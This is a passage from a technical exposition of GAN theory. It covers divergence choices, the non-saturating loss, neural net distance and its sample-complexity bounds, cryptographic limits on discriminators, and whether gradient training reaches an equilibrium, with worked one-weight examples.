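| KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 JSD | 0.68 | 0.26 |

JSD behaves in a way that lies between the two KL divergences. It is lower for the broad fit than for the single-mode fit, as forward KL is, but by a much smaller margin. If the modes move out to +10 and −10, the broad fit has a variance of 101, and most of its samples fall where there are almost no data. Its JSD rises to 0.40, compared with 0.22 for the single-mode fit, so the single-mode fit is now better under JSD, as it is under reverse KL.

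Nowozin and colleagues found a similar order when they fitted one bell curve to a lopsided mixture. The best fit had mean 1.01 and standard deviation 1.83 under forward KL, 1.31 and 1.75 under JSD, and 1.58 and 1.63 under reverse KL. Small networks trained on each loss came close to these values, and each scored best on the divergence it was trained with.

The Wasserstein distance is also lower for the broad fit, because a generator that covers only one mode leaves half the probability 6 units from where it should be. But minimizing this distance doesn't guarantee realistic samples. The earlier generator outputs its single weight w whatever the noise. When the real data are 0 and 10, its Wasserstein distance is 5 for every w from 0 to 10, so an output of 5, which never occurs in the data, scores no worse than an output of 0.

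### The non-saturating loss

Most ordinary GANs replace the original generator loss with one that Goodfellow and colleagues suggested. The generator minimises the average of −log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))), while the discriminator's loss stays the same. Discriminators usually compute a score d and convert it to a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The slope of the original loss with respect to d is −D, and the slope of the new one is −(1 − D). The new loss is called non-saturating because its slope stays large when the discriminator is confident that a sample is fake. If the discriminator gives a sample a 0.001 probability of being real, the original slope has size 0.001 and the new one 0.999.

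The change also alters what the generator minimises. Arjovsky and Bottou worked this out for the case where the discriminator is optimal and both distributions have densities:

1. Hold D at D*, the best discriminator for the current generator, whose distribution is p₀. Split the new loss into two parts: −log D* = log((1 − D*)/D*) − log(1 − D*).
2. The ratio (1 − D*)/D* equals p₀/p_data, so the first part averages to E_g[log(p₀/p_data)]. This differs from KL(p_g ‖ p_data) by KL(p_g ‖ p₀), which is at its minimum of zero when p_g = p₀. Its slope there is zero, so the first part has the same slope as the reverse KL.
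3. The second part is minus the original loss, whose slope with D held at D* is that of 2 JSD.

The generator's update therefore follows the slope of KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 JSD(p_data, p_g).

Shannon and colleagues showed that the minus sign is harmless, although it suggests that the update pushes the two distributions apart, and Arjovsky and Bottou wrote that it "seems like a fault in the update". If m is the equal mixture of p_data and p_g, the logarithms combine into 2 KL(m ‖ p_data), which is never negative and is zero only at p_g = p_data. Shannon and colleagues also corrected the 2014 paper's statement that the new loss has the same end point as the old one. This is true if the generator can match the data, but otherwise the two losses can have different best fits. In the last row of the table, where the modes are at +3 and −3, the non-saturating loss is lower for the single-mode fit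 and JSD is lower for the broad fit.

Suppose a generator omits 10% of the real data and reproduces the rest in the right proportions. With the best discriminator, this puts the original objective 0.072 above its minimum and the non-saturating one only 0.033. Now suppose the generator covers all the data, but 10% of its samples fall where real data never occur. The original objective is again 0.072 above its minimum, because JSD is symmetric, but the non-saturating one is infinite. When one of the two errors is unavoidable, the non-saturating objective therefore favors dropping modes. Forward KL favors the opposite error, since any omission makes it infinite.

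Shannon and colleagues tested the theory on a mixture of two bell curves, with a generator that could produce only one. After 4,000 generator updates, training had come close to the minimum of JSD with the original loss and to the minimum of 2 KL(m ‖ p_data) with the non-saturating loss. Both runs used a small discriminator updated five times per generator step, so the result doesn't depend on a perfect discriminator.

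The derivation no longer applies to large image generators, because the supports are thin and the reverse KL is infinite. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled this case by treating the discriminator's remaining errors as random noise, and found that the generator's updates would have infinite variance. They conceded that their assumptions about the noise were too strong, but in their DCGAN experiments the non-saturating gradients did become larger and noisier as the new discriminator improved, and updates that used them made the samples clearly worse. The non-saturating loss thus avoids the vanishing gradient but can make training unstable.

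A generator trained with a loss that tolerates dropped modes hasn't necessarily dropped any. Shannon and colleagues looked for dropped modes in StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces trained with the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty. If StyleGAN never produced some kinds of face, a good discriminator would rate real examples of them as far more likely to be real than generated. The discriminator could easily tell most real images from generated ones, but the researchers found no group of real images with such extreme ratings. The test can reveal only omissions that the discriminator has learned to detect.

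## What does fooling a limited discriminator prove?

A real discriminator has a fixed number of weights and a finite training set, so two assumptions of the 2014 proof don't hold for it. If it has reached the best weights its architecture allows and still can't distinguish generated samples from real ones, then every function its network can compute has nearly the same average on both. Whether p_g is also close to p_data depends on the number of examples, the size of the discriminator and the kind of generator.

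### A training set is far from its own distribution

Even with networks of unlimited capacity, the best generator for a finite training set memorises it and returns its examples at random. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out how far such a generator can be from the distribution the examples were drawn from.

Their Lemma 1 compares a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with a generator that has memorised m samples from it. Each coordinate of a Gaussian sample is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so a typical sample has length about 1. The JSD between the Gaussian and the generator's distribution is log 2, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1, even if m is a large power of d, provided d is large enough.

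The JSD result holds in any dimension, because the memorising generator puts all its probability on m points, and the Gaussian gives those points probability zero. The Wasserstein result needs many dimensions. The squared distance between two independent draws is a sum of d small terms. It averages 2 and, for large d, is almost always close to that, so a new draw lies about 1.4 from every sample. With d = 1,000, the chance that it lies within 1.2 of a given sample is less than 3 in 100 billion. Even with a million samples, the chance that it lies within 1.2 of any of them is less than 1 in 30,000. Nearly all the probability must therefore move at least 1.2.

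A generator that has memorised the training set is therefore at distance zero from the training data but more than 1 from p_data. If a generator is perfect, so that p_g equals p_data, a fresh set of its samples is still at a Wasserstein distance of at least 1.1 from the training set, and at a JSD of log 2. Under either measure, the perfect generator scores worse on the training data than the one that memorised them.

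Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise to both sets of samples to remedy vanishing gradients, but the JSD can stay near its maximum of log 2 unless there is a lot of noise. Arora and colleagues prove that two sample sets from the same Gaussian, with noise added, still have a JSD within 1/m of log 2 if the typical length of the noise is below a small constant divided by √(log m).

### Neural net distance

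Real GANs don't minimise JSD or Wasserstein distance exactly, because their discriminators are networks of limited size. Arora and colleagues therefore define a distance that depends on the discriminator:

d_F(p_data, p_g) = max over D in F of |E_data[D(x)] − E_g[D(x)]|

F is the set of all discriminators with outputs between 0 and 1 that a given architecture can produce. If F were the set of all functions with outputs in that range, d_F would be the total variation distance. If F were the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions, d_F would be a form of the Wasserstein distance. When F is a set of neural networks, d_F is called the neural net distance. A more general version replaces D with φ(D), for a chosen function φ, to include losses with logarithms.

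For example, suppose the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each discriminator is a single neuron that outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Suppose also that a generator produces only the hundred values 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, each equally often. The neural net distance between its samples and the real data is 0.005, because the shares of each above any threshold differ by at most that much. The total variation distance, however, is 1, the maximum. A larger discriminator with a narrow spike at each of the hundred values could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

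The advantage of neural net distance is that one can estimate it from a moderate number of samples. Theorem 3.1 concerns discriminators with p weights and says that if each of the two distributions is represented by at least

m = c p Δ² log(L L_φ p/ε)/ε²

samples, then the distance between the samples is within ε of the distance between the distributions, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). Here c is an unspecified constant, Δ limits the size of φ, L_φ limits its slope, and L limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its weights. Leaving these aside, about p log p/ε² samples are enough. The original logarithm is unbounded, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it does cover the common variant log(δ + (1 − δ)D) with a small positive δ.

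The proof counts discriminators:

1. Fix one discriminator. By a standard bound on averages, the chance that its average over m samples is off by more than ε/4 shrinks exponentially with mε².
2. There are infinitely many settings of the weights, but settings that are close together give nearly the same outputs. A finite grid therefore suffices, with a point near every possible setting. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about p log(L L_φ p/ε).
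3. The chance that any discriminator on the grid is off by more than ε/4 is at most the number of grid points times the chance for one of them. This is tiny once mε² is well above p log(L L_φ p/ε).
4. Moving from a grid point to a nearby discriminator changes the true average by at most ε/8 and the sample average by at most ε/8. Every discriminator is therefore off by at most ε/2 on the real data, and by the same argument on the generated data, which gives ε in total.

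This result holds at every step of training, even though training reuses the same real examples and each new generator depends on them. The bound for the real data covers all discriminators at once and doesn't involve the generator. The result does require fresh samples from each generator and fewer than e^p training steps. Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, similarly found that the set of discriminators must be small enough but that the size of the generator doesn't matter.

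### The cost of a weaker distance

The same theorem has an unwelcome consequence, Corollary 3.2. A generator that only returns random picks from a fixed set of about p log p/ε² samples of p_data has a neural net distance of at most ε from p_data, so no discriminator with p weights can tell the two apart by more than ε. Giving the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because the limit is its capacity.

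For a discriminator with a million weights and ε = 0.1, p log p/ε² is about 1.4 billion (1,000,000 × 13.8/0.01). This omits the constants, so it indicates only the scale.

For a discriminator of this size, the theorem would require 1.4 billion training images. MNIST has 60,000 and ImageNet has somewhat more than ten million, so the theorem does not guarantee that the distance measured in training is the true one. The corollary proves that some generator can fool this discriminator with a list of only 1.4 billion images, though training may not find such a generator. The list has far more variety than people usually associate with mode collapse, but it can still be a small part of the data. If faces varied independently in 40 yes-or-no features, there would be 1.1 trillion combinations, and the list could contain at most 0.13% of them.

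A neural net distance of exactly zero can prove that two distributions are equal, even when the discriminators are very small. Zhang and colleagues prove that a set of discriminators identifies the true distribution if weighted sums of its members can approximate every bounded continuous function. Even networks with a single neuron meet this condition. The thresholds in the example also identify the distribution, since two distributions that agree at every threshold are equal. With finite data, however, one can only establish that the distance is small, and the hundred values had a distance of just 0.005.

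If the discriminators are too simple, even a distance of zero is weak evidence that the generator has recovered the data distribution. *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* shows that a restricted set of discriminators leads to moment matching, in which the generator reproduces only certain averages of the data. In the earlier example, the data come from an equal mixture of bell curves centred at +3 and −3. If every discriminator has the form a + bx + cx², its average depends only on the distribution's mean and variance. A single bell curve with mean 0 and variance 10 matches the data in both, so its distance from the data is zero, even though it fills the gap between the modes.

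### Generators that fool every feasible discriminator

An exponentially large discriminator would detect any serious error, because it could approximate every 1-Lipschitz function and so measure the Wasserstein distance, but nobody could build one. A discriminator of practical size has to be polynomial, meaning that the number of weights grows no faster than some fixed power of the dimension. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence that such a discriminator can miss serious errors even when it is much larger than the generator.

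The argument comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a function that stretches a short string of random bits into a longer string that no efficient test, meaning no polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, can distinguish from truly random bits. The generator is local if each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits, however long the strings are. Nobody has proved that local pseudorandom generators exist, but cryptographers widely believe they do. Goldreich's generator, the leading candidate, computes each output bit by applying one fixed rule to a few randomly chosen input bits, and several broad families of attack provably fail against it.

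Chen and colleagues prove that if local pseudorandom generators exist, then for many target distributions there is a GAN generator with the following two properties. Its Wasserstein distance from the target stays above a fixed positive constant. But no discriminator of polynomial size, depth and slope can produce more than a negligible gap in average output. The generator has polynomial size and a constant number of layers, so it is simpler than the discriminators it fools. It works as follows:

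1. Turn each of the m Gaussian noise inputs into a number that is almost always exactly +1 or −1, using a steep ramp.
2. Apply the local pseudorandom generator to get a longer string of bits. Each bit depends on only a few inputs, so a small network can compute it.
3. Use groups of these bits as the binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1.
4. Feed these numbers into a network that would produce the target distribution exactly if they were truly random.

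If a polynomial-size discriminator could tell the result from the target, attaching it to steps 3 and 4 would give an efficient test that tells the pseudorandom bits from random ones. By assumption, no such test exists. But m bits can take only 2^m values, so almost all of the generator's probability is on at most 2^m outputs. The theorem applies to targets that are far from every distribution on so few points, such as the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube or the output of a typical random network whose layers grow steadily wider.

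This result is stronger than Corollary 3.2 in two ways. It concerns the true averages, so more data wouldn't help. And another generator of moderate size matches the target perfectly, so the failure doesn't come from too limited a generator family.

Chen and colleagues also tested Goldreich's construction with 50 input bits and 200 output bits, each computed from five inputs, so it can produce at most 2^50 of the 2^200 possible strings. By a counting argument, at least 97% of all strings differ from every one of its outputs in more than 40 of the 200 positions, whereas two random strings differ in about 100. The researchers trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, to separate its output from random strings. On test data, all four did worse than a discriminator that always outputs ½. Ordinary training therefore found no successful discriminator of these sizes,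 but one may still exist.

The generator in the experiment was built by hand, and Chen and colleagues think GAN training is quite unlikely to produce one like it. Training may favour simpler generators, though they leave this as an open direction. They also suggest that requiring closeness in Wasserstein distance may be too strict. Samples that pass every polynomial-time test should be good enough for any polynomial-time application. However, the discriminator in a GAN is only one such test, and proving that an explicit generator passes even a restricted class of them is very hard. A proof for tests computed by networks of constant depth and slightly more than linear size would separate the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹, which was a major open problem when they wrote.

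### Matching the discriminator to the generator

Corollary 3.2 depends on a generator that can return a list of memorised points. If the generator's architecture rules this out, a small discriminator may be enough. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) developed this idea in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*. They require the discriminators to be strong only against distributions that the chosen generators can produce. For those distributions, a small gap in the discriminators' average output must imply a small Wasserstein distance. A generator that drops well-separated modes is far from the data in Wasserstein distance, so these discriminators would detect it.

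The simplest case is when the data and all possible p_g are Gaussian, with limits on their means and variances. Discriminators made of a single neuron then suffice. The neuron computes max(0, v·x + b), where v is a vector of length at most 1 and b is a number. If the variance is the same in every direction, the Wasserstein distance is at most √d times the largest gap that such a neuron can produce, up to a constant. For the Gaussian in Lemma 1, of the order of d/η² samples are therefore enough for a Wasserstein error of η. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.1, that is 100,000 samples, omitting constants. A million memorised samples from the same distribution were still at a distance of about 1.2, because memorising them makes no use of the knowledge that the distribution is Gaussian.

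Bai and colleagues extend this to generators that are invertible neural networks, for which one can recover the noise z from the sample x. The argument has three steps:

1. The density of such a generator at x depends on the density of the recovered noise and on how much the network stretches space there. The inverse of the network is itself a network with the same number of layers, so a discriminator with slightly more layers than the generator can compute the logarithm of the density.
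2. A discriminator can then also compute f(x) = log p_data(x) − log p_g(x), provided the data come from an invertible network of the same kind. The average of f on real data minus its average on generated data is KL(p_data ‖ p_g) + KL(p_g ‖ p_data).
3. The best discriminator does at least as well as f, so a small gap means that both KL divergences are small. For these generators, the squared Wasserstein distance is at most a constant times their sum.

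The number of samples needed is polynomial in the dimension d, but it can be very large. The sampling error in their bound is √(d⁴ log n/(δ⁴n)), where n is the number of examples and δ, at most 1, is the smallest standard deviation of the noise inputs. For images with 784 pixels and δ = 1, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 10^15 examples, again omitting constants.

Invertible networks also need as many noise inputs as there are pixels, so they can't produce data on a thin surface, where the KL divergences would be infinite. For generators with fewer inputs that never send two noise vectors to the same sample, Bai and colleagues add Gaussian noise to both distributions and choose how much to add as part of the optimisation. They again prove that a small value of the resulting measure implies a small Wasserstein distance. This doesn't conflict with the cryptographic result, because the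 steep ramp in Chen and colleagues' generator sends all sufficiently large noise values to +1, so many noise vectors produce the same sample. Bai and colleagues say that some restriction on the generator is necessary, because arbitrary networks could probably compute pseudorandom functions.

The main weakness of these guarantees is the assumption that the real data come from the same family as the generator. Bai and colleagues conclude that this is probably false for invertible networks and real images. Their experiments offer some hope that the guarantees hold more widely. They trained WGANs with ordinary networks, which their theorems don't cover, on points from a circle and from a spiral. The gap found by a freshly trained discriminator rose and fell with the Wasserstein distance, and the generators learned both data sets well. But these data have only two dimensions, where even a generator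 that had memorised its training samples would be close to the distribution.

Bai and colleagues suspect that GANs lack variety because training fails to reach the optimum, rather than because the discriminators are too weak or there is too little data. They point out that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's samples from real data. In Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment, for example, a new discriminator reached nearly perfect accuracy against a trained DCGAN. In such cases the generator has fooled only the discriminator it was trained with, and none of the guarantees apply.

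Liang (2018), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, gives a bound on the squared total variation distance that has three terms. The first is small if the discriminators can approximate log(p_data/p_g) for every possible generator, the second is small if some generator is close to the data, and the third is a sampling error that grows with the size of both networks. A larger discriminator reduces the first term but increases the third, so Liang describes the choice of discriminator as a trade-off. For data produced by certain deep networks, and for Gaussian data, he found pairs of generator and discriminator architectures that need close to the smallest possible number of examples.

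Kühl and Gottschalk (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes*, use a similar division for JSD. They choose smooth, invertible generators and a matching set of discriminators so that only the sampling errors remain. The JSD then falls as n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. They prove this even when the n examples are dependent because they come from a single time series of a chaotic system, such as a simulation of turbulence. Their theorem assumes a smooth density that is positive everywhere and ideal sets of functions that real networks can only approximate.

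### How many examples are needed

Without a known family of generators, one can assume only that p_data has a smooth density. Liang derived the minimax rate for this case, which is how fast the error of the best possible method falls with n for the least favourable distribution in the class. The error is of the order of

n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)) or n^(−1/2), whichever is larger.

Here α is the smoothness of the density, roughly the number of its derivatives that are bounded, and β is the smoothness of the discriminators that define the distance. The Wasserstein distance corresponds to β = 1 and total variation to β = 0. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Adversarial Losses* (2018), by Singh and colleagues, obtained the same improved upper bound.

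The dimension d is in the denominator of the exponent, so when d is large, the Wasserstein error falls very slowly as examples are added. The table gives the factor by which the number of examples must grow to halve the error.

| Dimension | Smoothness α = 1 | Smoothness α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 19 | 1,450 | 12 |
| 43 | 5.9 million | 53 |
| 784 | 10^118 | 10^22 |

Very smooth discriminators avoid the problem. If β is at least d/2, the rate is n^(−1/2) in any dimension, but the distance is then so weak that a small value is little evidence that the distributions are close. Neural net distance has the same trade-off.

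The rates in the table also require smoothing the data. For a GAN fitted directly to the raw training set, Liang gives a slower bound, which in high dimension is n^(−β/d) plus the error of the best available generator. Under that bound, halving the Wasserstein error in 19 dimensions would take 2^19, or about 520,000, times as many examples. One way to smooth the data is to add Gaussian noise to each training batch, which Arjovsky and Bottou proposed to counter vanishing gradients. With the right amount of noise, this technique can therefore also discourage memorisation.

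Liang's formula also limits Kühl and Gottschalk's result. For densities that stay well above zero, JSD behaves like a squared distance with β = 0, so the best guaranteed rate is n^(−2α/(2α+d)). This is at least as fast as n^(−1/2) only if α is at least d/2, so in 784 dimensions the density would need about 392 well-behaved derivatives.

The distribution of images may be easier to estimate than their number of pixels suggests, because images probably lie near a surface of much lower dimension. *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (2025) constructs a generative estimator for smooth densities on such a surface, without knowing the surface in advance. The estimator reaches the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, for the Wasserstein distance and all distances defined by smoother discriminators.

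This may still not be enough. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) cites two estimates of this surface's dimension for ImageNet, at most 19 and at most 43, while the images themselves have over 150,000 dimensions. The paper concludes that even 19 or 43 dimensions are too many to learn the distribution from a realistic number of examples. It also notes that models improve much faster in practice, with a loss that falls roughly as n^(−0.3) for images in a 64-dimensional space. At that rate, ten times as much data halves the part of the loss that can still be reduced. Real images may therefore be much easier to learn than the worst case, but the loss is not a distance between distributions, so its fall doesn't prove that p_g approaches p_data at the same rate.

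Conditional generators also have to learn a distribution for each condition, a problem that *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (2026) analyses for continuous conditions. To learn the distribution of scans at one exact age, for example, a method has to pool scans from patients of similar ages. A narrow age range leaves too few scans, but a wider one mixes different distributions. Class labels don't require pooling, but if the classes share no structure, the method has to learn each one from its own examples.

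Measuring a trained generator's distance from the data is subject to nearly the same rates. Liang describes later work in which he proved that, when β is below d/2, estimating the distance between two unknown smooth distributions from samples has nearly the same minimax rate as learning a distribution. This condition includes the Wasserstein distance in three or more dimensions.

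## Does training reach an equilibrium?

The guarantees for limited discriminators apply only if the generator ends up fooling the best discriminator of that size. For training to reach that point, the game must have an equilibrium, or something close to one, and small gradient steps must lead to it. The 2014 proof meets both conditions by allowing each network to be any function, but either condition can fail for real networks.

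### Games with no equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to some other choice, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Arora and colleagues point out that it is easy to build small GANs that also lack such an equilibrium.

In Farnia and Ozdaglar's example, the generator's bell curve is too narrow for the data. Their theorem rules out an equilibrium in this case for the original loss, all the f-GANs that Nowozin and colleagues listed and, for one-dimensional data, the Wasserstein loss. If the generator's curve is too wide instead, the Wasserstein game does have an equilibrium. Real data are relatively more common near the centre, so the best critic gives its highest score there. The generator does best by staying centred and as narrow as it can be, which is also its closest match to the data.

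Majumdar (2025) claims in *Dictionary–Transform Generative Adversarial Networks* that when both networks are linear, an equilibrium always exists and recovers the true generator. The proof treats the objective as convex in the generator's weights, but the minus sign on the generator's term makes it concave. The recovery claim also fails. For any fixed discriminator, the generator lowers the objective by making its outputs larger, so its weights end up at the size limit whatever the data are.

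### Mixtures of generators

A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random, with equal probabilities, can't be beaten on average. Similarly, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives an equilibrium when each player may choose at random among many strategies. That could take infinitely many generators, but Arora and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that a finite number is enough for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than ε by changing alone. They assume that a single generator can put nearly all its probability on any chosen point. The argument then runs as follows:

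1. Draw T points from p_data, and for each one take a generator that produces almost nothing else.
2. For each sample, pick one of these generators at random. The mixture then behaves like the memorised list of Corollary 3.2, so if T is about p log p/ε², no discriminator with p weights can gain more than ε.
3. Let the discriminator output ½ everywhere. Every generator then gets the same score, so the generator has nothing to gain by changing.

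Theorem 4.3 turns the mixture into a single network with one more layer than each generator. The noise passes through all T generators, and a small added circuit picks one at random and switches off the others by sending them a large negative input. The combined network has about p² log p/ε² weights. If each generator has p = 1 million weights and ε = 0.1, the mixture has about 1.4 billion generators and the combined network has about 1.4 × 10^15 weights, omitting constants.

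This equilibrium can have very small support, so a GAN could reach it and still miss most of the data distribution. Arora and colleagues also warn that ordinary training may not find the equilibrium, even though it exists.

They tested a much smaller mixture, with five generators and five discriminators whose probabilities were learned. On CIFAR-10 it raised the Inception score of a DCGAN from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single DCGAN with five times as many weights reached only 7.34, so the improvement did not come from size alone. They had to add a term to the loss to stop some components from dropping out.

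### A game with one weight on each side

Even when an equilibrium exists and is unique, gradient steps can move away from it. Suppose every real example is the number 0, and the generator outputs its only weight, θ, whatever the noise. The critic computes −ψx, where ψ is its only weight. Its average score on real data minus its average on generated data is

V = θψ.

The critic adjusts ψ to raise V, and the generator adjusts θ to lower it. The critic can improve whenever θ isn't zero, and the generator can improve whenever ψ isn't zero. The only equilibrium is therefore θ = ψ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data exactly.

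The slope of V is ψ with respect to θ, and θ with respect to ψ. If both players take a step of size h at the same time, the new values are θ − hψ and ψ + hθ. The sum of their squares is

(θ − hψ)² + (ψ + hθ)² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²).

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the factor is √1.01, or about 1.005, so the distance grows about 145-fold over 1,000 steps.

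Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the generator is almost correct after 16 steps, at θ = −0.03. But the critic's slope, ψ, is then at its steepest, 1.08, so the generator overshoots to θ = −1.17. The slope changes sign, and the cycle repeats. Smaller steps only slow the growth in the pair's distance from equilibrium. With h = 0.01, the distance grows by 65% over 10,000 steps, and with infinitely small steps the pair would circle at a constant distance.

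In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) analysed this game for a range of losses and proved that simultaneous steps move away from the equilibrium under the original GAN loss too, whatever the step size and starting point. Alternating steps, as in the 2014 algorithm, do better but still don't converge. In the game V = θψ with h = 0.1, they keep the distance from the equilibrium between 0.97 and 1.03 forever.

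### Damping the circles

Nothing in V pushes ψ towards zero once the generator is right. Mescheder and colleagues therefore penalise the discriminator's slope. They propose two versions, R₁ on real data and R₂ on generated data:

R₁ = (γ/2) E_data[‖∇D(x)‖²], R₂ = (γ/2) E_g[‖∇D(x)‖²]

In the one-weight game the slope is −ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal γψ²/2, and the critic's update becomes ψ + h(θ − γψ). If γ is less than 2, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by an average of √(1 − γh + h²). The h² term is the outward drift described earlier, and the γh term is the damping, so the pair converges if γ is larger than h. With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, the factor is √0.91, or about 0.954, and less than 1% of the starting distance remains after 100 steps. At γ = 2 the pair stops circling and moves almost straight to the equilibrium.

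The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues doesn't have this effect, because it pulls the critic's slope towards 1 instead of 0, so the critic still pushes the generator even when θ is exactly right.

Another remedy changes the updates but not the loss. In *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017), Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues proposed optimistic updates, where each player steps along twice its current gradient minus its previous one. This amounts to predicting the opponent's next move from its last.

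| Method, with h = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1 | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 145 |
| Alternating steps | about 1 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.006 |
| Simultaneous steps with a penalty, γ = 1 | less than 10^−20 |

The proof that optimistic updates converge assumes a game like this one, in which V is linear in each player's weights. V isn't linear in the weights of real networks, and Farnia and Ozdaglar, citing later work, note that optimistic updates can then also settle at points that are not local equilibria.

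### Convergence near a solution

For real networks, most proofs concern only what happens close to an equilibrium. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, prove that simultaneous training with sufficiently small steps converges if it starts near enough to one, under four assumptions:

1. At the equilibrium, p_g equals p_data and the discriminator outputs ½ on all the data.
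2. The loss is curved at that point. The original loss is, but the Wasserstein loss is linear in the critic's output.
3. Any small change to the weights either leaves the pair at an equivalent equilibrium or has an effect that shows up in the second derivatives.
4. All generators close to the equilibrium have the same support as the data.

The result is surprising because a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere provides no gradient to hold the generator in place. But the curvature of the loss damps the discriminator's movements, and this damps the generator's movements too because each network's updates depend on the other. Similarly, in the one-weight game, the penalty acts only on ψ, but θ also converges.

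Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate the second assumption with data distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The generator multiplies uniform noise by a weight a, and the discriminator multiplies x² by its own weight. In this example, the original GAN converges, while the WGAN orbits the solution. Nagarajan and Kolter stress that their theorem doesn't show such an equilibrium exists or that training will get near it.

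The fourth assumption fails in the one-weight game, since any change to θ moves the generated point off the real one. It is also doubtful for images, which probably lie on a thin surface. If the generator drifts slightly off such a surface, its support changes. The real data lie only on the surface, so they don't determine the discriminator's slope in directions that lead off it, and that slope can keep pushing a perfect generator away. Mescheder and colleagues prove that R₁ or R₂ fixes this. With either penalty, training converges locally even on thin surfaces, provided that some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it. Their comparison of methods distinguishes the two kinds of data:

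| Method | Data with a density | Data on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | converges locally | not always |
| WGAN, with clipping or gradient penalty | not always | not always |
| Noise added to all samples | converges locally | converges locally |
| R₁ or R₂ penalty | converges locally | converges locally |

In experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on large images of faces, training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse, while training with the R₁ penalty remained stable. On simple two-dimensional data, where the researchers could estimate the Wasserstein distance to the true distribution, training with R₁ or R₂ was slightly better than training without a penalty.

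### Two learning rates

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) give the two networks separate step sizes. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can stay close to its optimum, as Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped. Heusel and colleagues prove that training then converges to a local equilibrium, where no small change to either network alone would improve it.

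The proof requires both step sizes to shrink towards zero, with the generator's becoming negligible relative to the discriminator's. It also requires smooth gradients, which rules out networks with the common ReLU activation, max(0, x). The most demanding assumption is that, for each generator, the discriminator has a local optimum that attracts it and moves smoothly as the generator changes. This assumption also requires that a generator trained against that moving optimum have a point that attracts it, which is much of what one would want to prove. Even under these assumptions, p_g need not equal p_data when training converges.

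The one-weight game violates the first part of the assumption, because for any θ other than zero the critic can increase V without limit. With step sizes of 0.01 for the generator and 0.1 for the critic, the orbit still grows by a factor of √1.001 per step. Heusel and colleagues suggest adding weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, to satisfy the assumption. In this game, weight decay on the critic is the same as the gradient penalty.

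Heusel and colleagues found that separate step sizes for the generator and discriminator improved results for DCGANs and for WGANs with a gradient penalty. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which they introduced. FID compares the features that an image classifier computes from real and generated images, and a lower score is better.

### Hard games and easier ones

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2021) gives strong evidence that, for min-max problems in general, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find an equilibrium from every starting point. The paper considers smooth functions that need not be convex for the minimising player or concave for the maximising player, with linear constraints on the players' choices. For these problems, deciding whether even an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard.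 An approximate local solution always exists if the tolerance is loose enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that problem.

They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. An algorithm that can only query the function's values and slopes, as gradient training does, can need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the function's dimension, its steepness or the required precision.

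These are worst-case results, and in the proofs one player's move may limit what the other can do. A GAN's two networks have separate weights and no such constraint. The results therefore rule out a general method that is guaranteed to work, but they don't show that GANs trained on photographs are hard cases.

Training converges in some games with complicated losses. In *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021) study games in which the weights pass through nonlinear functions whose outputs are the inputs to a convex-concave game. If that inner game is strictly convex for one player or strictly concave for the other, training with infinitely small steps converges to its solution, even from far away, provided the nonlinear functions can reach the solution from the starting point. Without strictness the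 players may cycle, as in the game V = θψ, and adding a small penalty again restores convergence.

However, the theorem applies only if each output of the nonlinear functions has its own set of weights. The outputs of an ordinary network share weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to typical GANs.

### Good generators away from equilibrium

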